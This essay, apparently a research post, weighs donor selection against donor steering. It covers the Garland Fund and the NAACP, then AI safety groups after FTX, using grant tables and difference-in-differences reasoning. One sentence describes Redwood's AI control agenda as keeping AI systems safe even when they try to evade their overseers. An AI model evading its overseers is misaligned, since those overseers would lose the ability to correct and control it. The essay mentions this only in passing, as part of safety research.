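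She also read the fund's own records. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the fund's board, had recommended five priorities, with opposition to lynching first and school funding last. In May 1929 the fund's directors stopped taking applications and decided to choose their own projects. That October a committee proposed spending about $300,000 on a campaign for equal rights. The proposal allotted $10,000 to work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget.

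The most revealing letters date from March 1930, when the committee was cutting the plan to $100,000. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send a revised proposal. White asked Johnson for advice. Johnson replied that Ernst probably wanted "the legalistic ones" included, but that White ought to make "ours". White then told Ernst that he would get what he wanted if he specified it. When White sent the draft, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship".

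The letters show that White wrote his memo to suit a funder, though historians had long treated it as the NAACP's own plan. Anyone who read only the finished proposal would have thought the same, because it was meant to persuade the fund's directors that the NAACP was the right organization for the job.

The March letters do not show that White opposed the school campaign. None of the passages Francis quotes from them mentions schools, and White told Johnson that the NAACP had people ready to begin lawsuits, including a voting case in Virginia. The minutes are also an imperfect guide to the board's priorities. A board that receives money for school lawsuits has to discuss them, so education would have taken up more of its meetings after 1931 even if its members still cared most about lynching.

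Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, reports that several leading scholars share Francis's view, but he disagrees with it. Dan Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarizes a debate in which Witt contends that the NAACP's leaders subtly turned the fund's money toward an agenda they already had. This is plausible because Johnson sat on the three-member committee that drew up the 1929 plan. The fund was also divided. Its directors approved the $100,000 by six votes to five, and Garland later complained that the gifts to the NAACP were not radical enough. If anyone captured the NAACP, it was a few of the fund's directors rather than Garland.

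Francis accepts that the NAACP had strategic reasons to seek available funding, but she thinks this explanation is incomplete because it ignores how little power Black leaders had over white funders. Few other large donors would support them. The NAACP's legal defense fund held only $1,068 in 1924, so an offer of $100,000 was hard to refuse.

A shortage of money then narrowed the campaign further. The approved plan covered segregated schools and railroad cars, jury discrimination, and housing. After the stock market crash, the fund's directors couldn't pay what they had promised, and by 1934 the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, had $10,000 to work with. He decided this was too little for national campaigns on both schools and transportation, and chose schools. According to Witt, the fund eventually paid barely $30,000 in total. Although donor preference may explain why lynching dropped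 out of the plan, the lack of money helps explain why only education survived.

### Donors who choose and donors who steer

Donors can change a field by choosing which organizations to fund, without changing any of those organizations. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the funding of the Black movement in the United States and found that foundations mostly responded to protests already under way and favored moderate, professional groups. On this account, donors often select organizations whose direction they already support instead of changing that direction.

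Suppose a field has ten nonprofits of equal size, three working on policy and seven on research. If a donor triples the budgets of the three policy nonprofits, policy's share of the field's spending rises from 30 to 56 percent, even though none of the ten has changed what it works on.

The Garland Fund probably both selected and steered the NAACP. Its directors first supported the NAACP in 1922 because they admired its campaign against lynching, and in 1930 they judged from its record in court that it could run their lawsuits. If Francis is right, they then steered it toward different work. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI looks like selection alone, because it came well after MIRI's turn to politics.

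Dates can help show whether a funder selected a nonprofit for its existing strategy or steered it toward a new one. They help less in a field with one dominant funder, because a nonprofit can spend years adjusting its plans in the hope of a grant. A draft strategy that predates any contact with the funder would be better evidence than the date of the first check.

If a donor selected a nonprofit to fund but did not change its views, the staff may have reached those views independently, and their reasons are worth considering. But the number of organizations that share those views would still be misleading, because organizations that disagreed may have closed or stayed too small for anyone to notice.

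## Comparing organizations with different funders

Every AI safety organization saw the release of ChatGPT, but only some had been counting on money from FTX or depended on Good Ventures. If the others changed course just as much, lost money and donors' wishes are weaker explanations for the shifts. No published study appears to make this comparison, so the evidence must come from accounts, grant lists and a few hand counts by interested readers.

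### How the comparison works

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose a researcher sorts nonprofits by whether they relied on FTX in 2022, then calculates how much of each group's spending went to policy. The figures in this example are invented.

| Organizations | Policy share in 2022 | Policy share in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to FTX | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
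| Not exposed | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Difference | | | 5 points |

Both groups encountered ChatGPT, new forecasts and friendlier legislators. The researcher therefore uses the 20-point change in the unexposed group to estimate how much the exposed group would have changed anyway, and attributes the other 5 points to exposure. She can't tell how much of the 20 points came from changed beliefs and how much from the political opening, because neither group experienced one without the other.

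Her estimate is right only if the two groups' policy shares would have changed by the same amount had FTX not collapsed. Data from earlier years can partly test this. If the exposed group's share was already growing 5 points faster before the collapse, the extra 5 points may just be a continuation of that trend.

The small number of organizations is an even greater problem. Suppose she has five in each group, and the changes within a group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Her 95 percent confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −17 to +27 points, so exposure could have pushed organizations strongly toward policy or strongly away from it. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, she would need about 70 organizations in each group. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on a hand-made table of events, covers only 129 organizations and other actors,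 including companies and government bodies.

### What seven organizations did

In the table, "lab equity" includes money from donors who own shares in AI companies.

| Organization | FTX money | Good Ventures money | Lab equity | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $6.6 million in 2022 | Large grants through Open Philanthropy | Through Good Ventures | Stayed with technical research |
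| 80,000 Hours | Unclear | Largest funder, through Open Philanthropy | Through Good Ventures | Narrowed its focus to AGI |
| MIRI | None among its largest donors | Large grants until 2020 | Through Moskovitz and Tallinn | Turned to policy and communication |
| Future of Life Institute | Little or none | Little or none in 2022 | Refuses AI companies' money; Tallinn is a director | Expanded its campaigning |
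| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None known | None known | Tallinn invested early in Anthropic | Gave more, to both policy and research |
| METR | Unclear | Unclear | Refuses money from AI companies and executives; has Tallinn's support | Stayed with evaluations |
| AI Futures Project | None, because it started later | Unclear | Through Tallinn | Began with forecasts for a wide audience |

Redwood Research stayed in technical research even though its listed grants fell by about two-thirds from 2022 to 2023, which is evidence against the idea that losing money pushed organizations into politics. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, on top of the FTX grant, but only $5.3 million in 2023, plus $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Redwood's income may have fallen less, since a grant can cover several years. By 2023 it had developed an agenda on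 AI control, which means finding ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade their overseers.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to an organization with no exposure to the Future Fund or Good Ventures. It started 2022 with net assets of $537 million, according to accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register. Vitalik Buterin had made it a very large gift in 2021. It received $21,898 in new donations in 2022, so neither funder can have been paying for much of its work. The institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and gives him no role in decisions.

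But the institute also had a financial shock. It lost $151 million on investments in 2022, almost as much as the Future Fund had committed to all its grantees by that September. It also gave $373 million in grants, which left it with less than $12 million. Much of the grant money probably went to related bodies, since the institute has covered its later deficits from an endowment.

Those grants make its spending shares misleading. The institute's own programs rose from 1 percent of its spending in 2022 to 33 percent in 2023, but the dollar amount rose only from $5.1 million to $5.4 million. The 2023 pause letter may have been the most influential thing any AI safety group did that year, yet it hardly shows in the institute's accounts.

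The larger increase came later, when the institute's spending on its own programs rose from $8.6 million in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, to $17.6 million in 2025. Media and outreach accounted for about $1.9 million of the 2024 total, according to unaudited figures in the 2024 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, and $5.8 million of the 2025 total. In February 2026, the institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, describes one advertisement about whether children will still grow up with human friends and teachers, and another in praise of the hands that built America. These themes appeal to a public worried about jobs and families, and a higher estimate of extinction risk would not by itself have led the institute to choose them.

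Money made this campaign possible but probably didn't trigger it, because the biggest increase came four years after Buterin's gift. The institute's strategy shift was mostly an expansion of earlier campaigning, such as the open letter on AI that came out of its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who was its only funder in 2025. It doesn't depend on Good Ventures, but Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, as did Moskovitz and FTX. Tallinn has said that how much he gives depends on his net worth, and that cryptocurrency prices and a shortage of cash limit it. His fund therefore could have had less to give after cryptocurrencies fell in 2022 and more after AI shares later rose, even without any money from FTX.

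METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and it told Transformer that it also refuses money from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Still, its donors connect it to several other organizations in the table. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists $1.4 million for METR's work, which was then part of the Alignment Research Center. Two years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $548,000 of Tallinn's money for METR, most of it to match other people's donations. A fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce Tallinn's gifts, even though they don't come from Anthropic.

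METR began in 2022, so it has almost no earlier record to compare. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has none. It received the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest recommendation of 2025, about $2 million. New groups can't show a shift in strategy, but they can change the mix of work in the field, and not always toward policy. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts a record 24 new organizations in 2024, many of them tiny technical specialists. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded another technical group, LawZero, in June 2025.

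In these cases, the two organizations that campaigned hardest, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, had ample money of their own, while Redwood lost a great deal of funding and kept doing research. We would expect roughly the opposite if lost money had driven the turn to politics. Savings may instead have allowed organizations to campaign without needing a funder's permission. Groups that relied on Good Ventures may also have avoided public fights that could embarrass the donor, in which case the donor's preferences slowed the turn to politics. Or Redwood's staff may have been much better at research than they would have been at lobbying.

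Seven organizations are too few to settle this, especially since MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are well known partly because they campaigned. A fair test would require choosing organizations by who funded them in 2022, before looking at what they did next.

### Policy and technical grants before and after 2022

Grant records should show whether funders with different sources of money moved toward policy together. The best available figures are below. *A genealogy of AI safety* provides the governance figures. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counts Open Philanthropy's technical grants, but it classifies most of them by name alone and warns of errors. The totals come from Longterm Wiki's copy of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page.

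| Grants, in millions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance, several funders | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 | – | – |
| Open Philanthropy, technical work except evaluations | – | 62.1 | 43.4 | 10.8 (projected) | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | 20 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 35 |

These figures suggest that governance funding was already growing before the political opening that followed ChatGPT's release. It nearly tripled in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, so that opening can't explain most of the increase. Some of the money may have come from the Future Fund. The figures are not enough to compare policy shares at two funders before and after 2022.

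Even this trend depends on what counts as governance. The series has no figure for 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, more than the series' total for governance grants in 2022.

If we combine the first two rows anyway, policy's share rises from 14 percent in 2022 to 30 percent in 2023. But *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, far below the $43.4 million that the other count lists for Open Philanthropy alone. With the lower figure, policy's share in 2023 would be 43 percent. That is 13 points higher, a difference more than twice the effect of exposure in the invented example.

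Evaluations like METR's are especially hard to classify. They are technical work, but the Future of Life Institute supported METR's partly to create measures that companies "can make commitments around", which is a policy aim. Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants in 2024 at the time of the count, and 68 percent of that went to evaluations. Even counting evaluations, its technical funding fell by more than half from 2022.

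That fall does not necessarily mean Open Philanthropy lost faith in research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Evaluations alone received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. A donor who sees governments paying for technical tests may prefer to fund advocacy, which governments are less likely to support.

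Open Philanthropy's categories don't distinguish policy grants from technical ones. For example, its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* describes $1.17 million for AI policy as part of the funder's general work on risks from advanced AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records are no easier to sort, since it gives nearly all its money for "general support". *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts 89 of its grantees and assigns about 86 percent of the money to AI, but it doesn't separate policy from technical work. The fund's ten largest recommendations of 2025 show why that would be difficult. One was for biosecurity, three were clearly for policy or journalism, and two were clearly for technical research. The other four, to MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Palisade Research (which tests AI systems) and Lightcone, could be counted as either policy and communication or technical work. Depending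 on how we classify them, policy and communication received between 30 and 83 percent of the money.

### Groups that share staff, ideas and funders

The comparison also assumes that FTX and Good Ventures don't influence organizations they don't fund, which is doubtful in AI safety. Redwood ran a shared office whose members came from Open Philanthropy, MIRI and METR's parent organization, among others. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six evaluators for the main track of Tallinn's 2025 grant round. That track recommended very little for MIRI, so their role isn't a sign of favoritism, but an argument that persuaded Bourgon and Soares could have influenced both MIRI's strategy and Tallinn's grants.

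Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of this common culture to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff wrote most of the field's influential early articles. They cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". If organizations with different funders read the same essays and employ each other's friends, they may shift together because they share a belief, whether or not it is correct.

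Unexposed organizations may also defer to Coefficient Giving in the hope of a first grant. Suppose that 10 of the 20 points by which policy's share rose in the unexposed group came from copying the exposed group. Without the copying, the unexposed group would have risen by 10 points, and the effect of exposure would be 15 points instead of 5. Such influence makes the comparison understate the effect of funding.

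Groups that had never taken FTX's money also faced new competition from its former grantees. A researcher could partly account for this by measuring how exposed each organization was to FTX. An organization that drew 60 percent of its 2022 income from FTX should have reacted more strongly than one that drew 5 percent.

### Missing closures and changing categories

Organizations that closed tend to be missing from the data. *A genealogy of AI safety* records only three closures in the field's history, and one was a team inside OpenAI. It omits the Center for AI Policy, which shut down in 2025.

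Closures can create an apparent shift in strategy. Suppose ten nonprofits of equal size relied on FTX. Five spent 10 percent of their money on policy and five spent 30 percent, so the average was 20 percent. If the first five went bankrupt, the average among the survivors would be 30 percent, even though none of them had changed its spending. A researcher comparing the two averages would conclude that reliance on FTX had led groups to change strategy, when it had only determined which groups survived.

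Changes in bookkeeping can do the same. In its later accounts, the Future of Life Institute moved about $658,000 of its 2023 spending from grants to other programs, which makes its own programs appear to have grown by 19 percent that year instead of 6. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total appears to double between 2022 and 2023, but the fund included $9.6 million from another program, Lightspeed Grants, at Tallinn's request. Without that money, the increase is a little under 50 percent. By 2024, the fund was dividing evaluators into main, freedom and fairness tracks, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. None of these tracks corresponds to policy or research.

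The fund may nonetheless hold the most useful unpublished records. Its evaluators enter how much good each additional dollar would do at an organization, and Tallinn enters how far to defer to each evaluator. Researchers might be able to use these numbers to separate a donor's preferences from the estimated value of the work. In 2025, the main-track evaluators recommended $46,000 for MIRI and the freedom-track evaluators recommended $1.56 million, so it mattered a great deal whom Tallinn deferred to. The numbers wouldn't measure preference perfectly, because he may defer to someone for her good judgment rather than because she shares his tastes. If the fund released the numbers for every round since 2019, a researcher could hold Tallinn's deference at its 2021 levels and see whether policy groups would have gained anyway.
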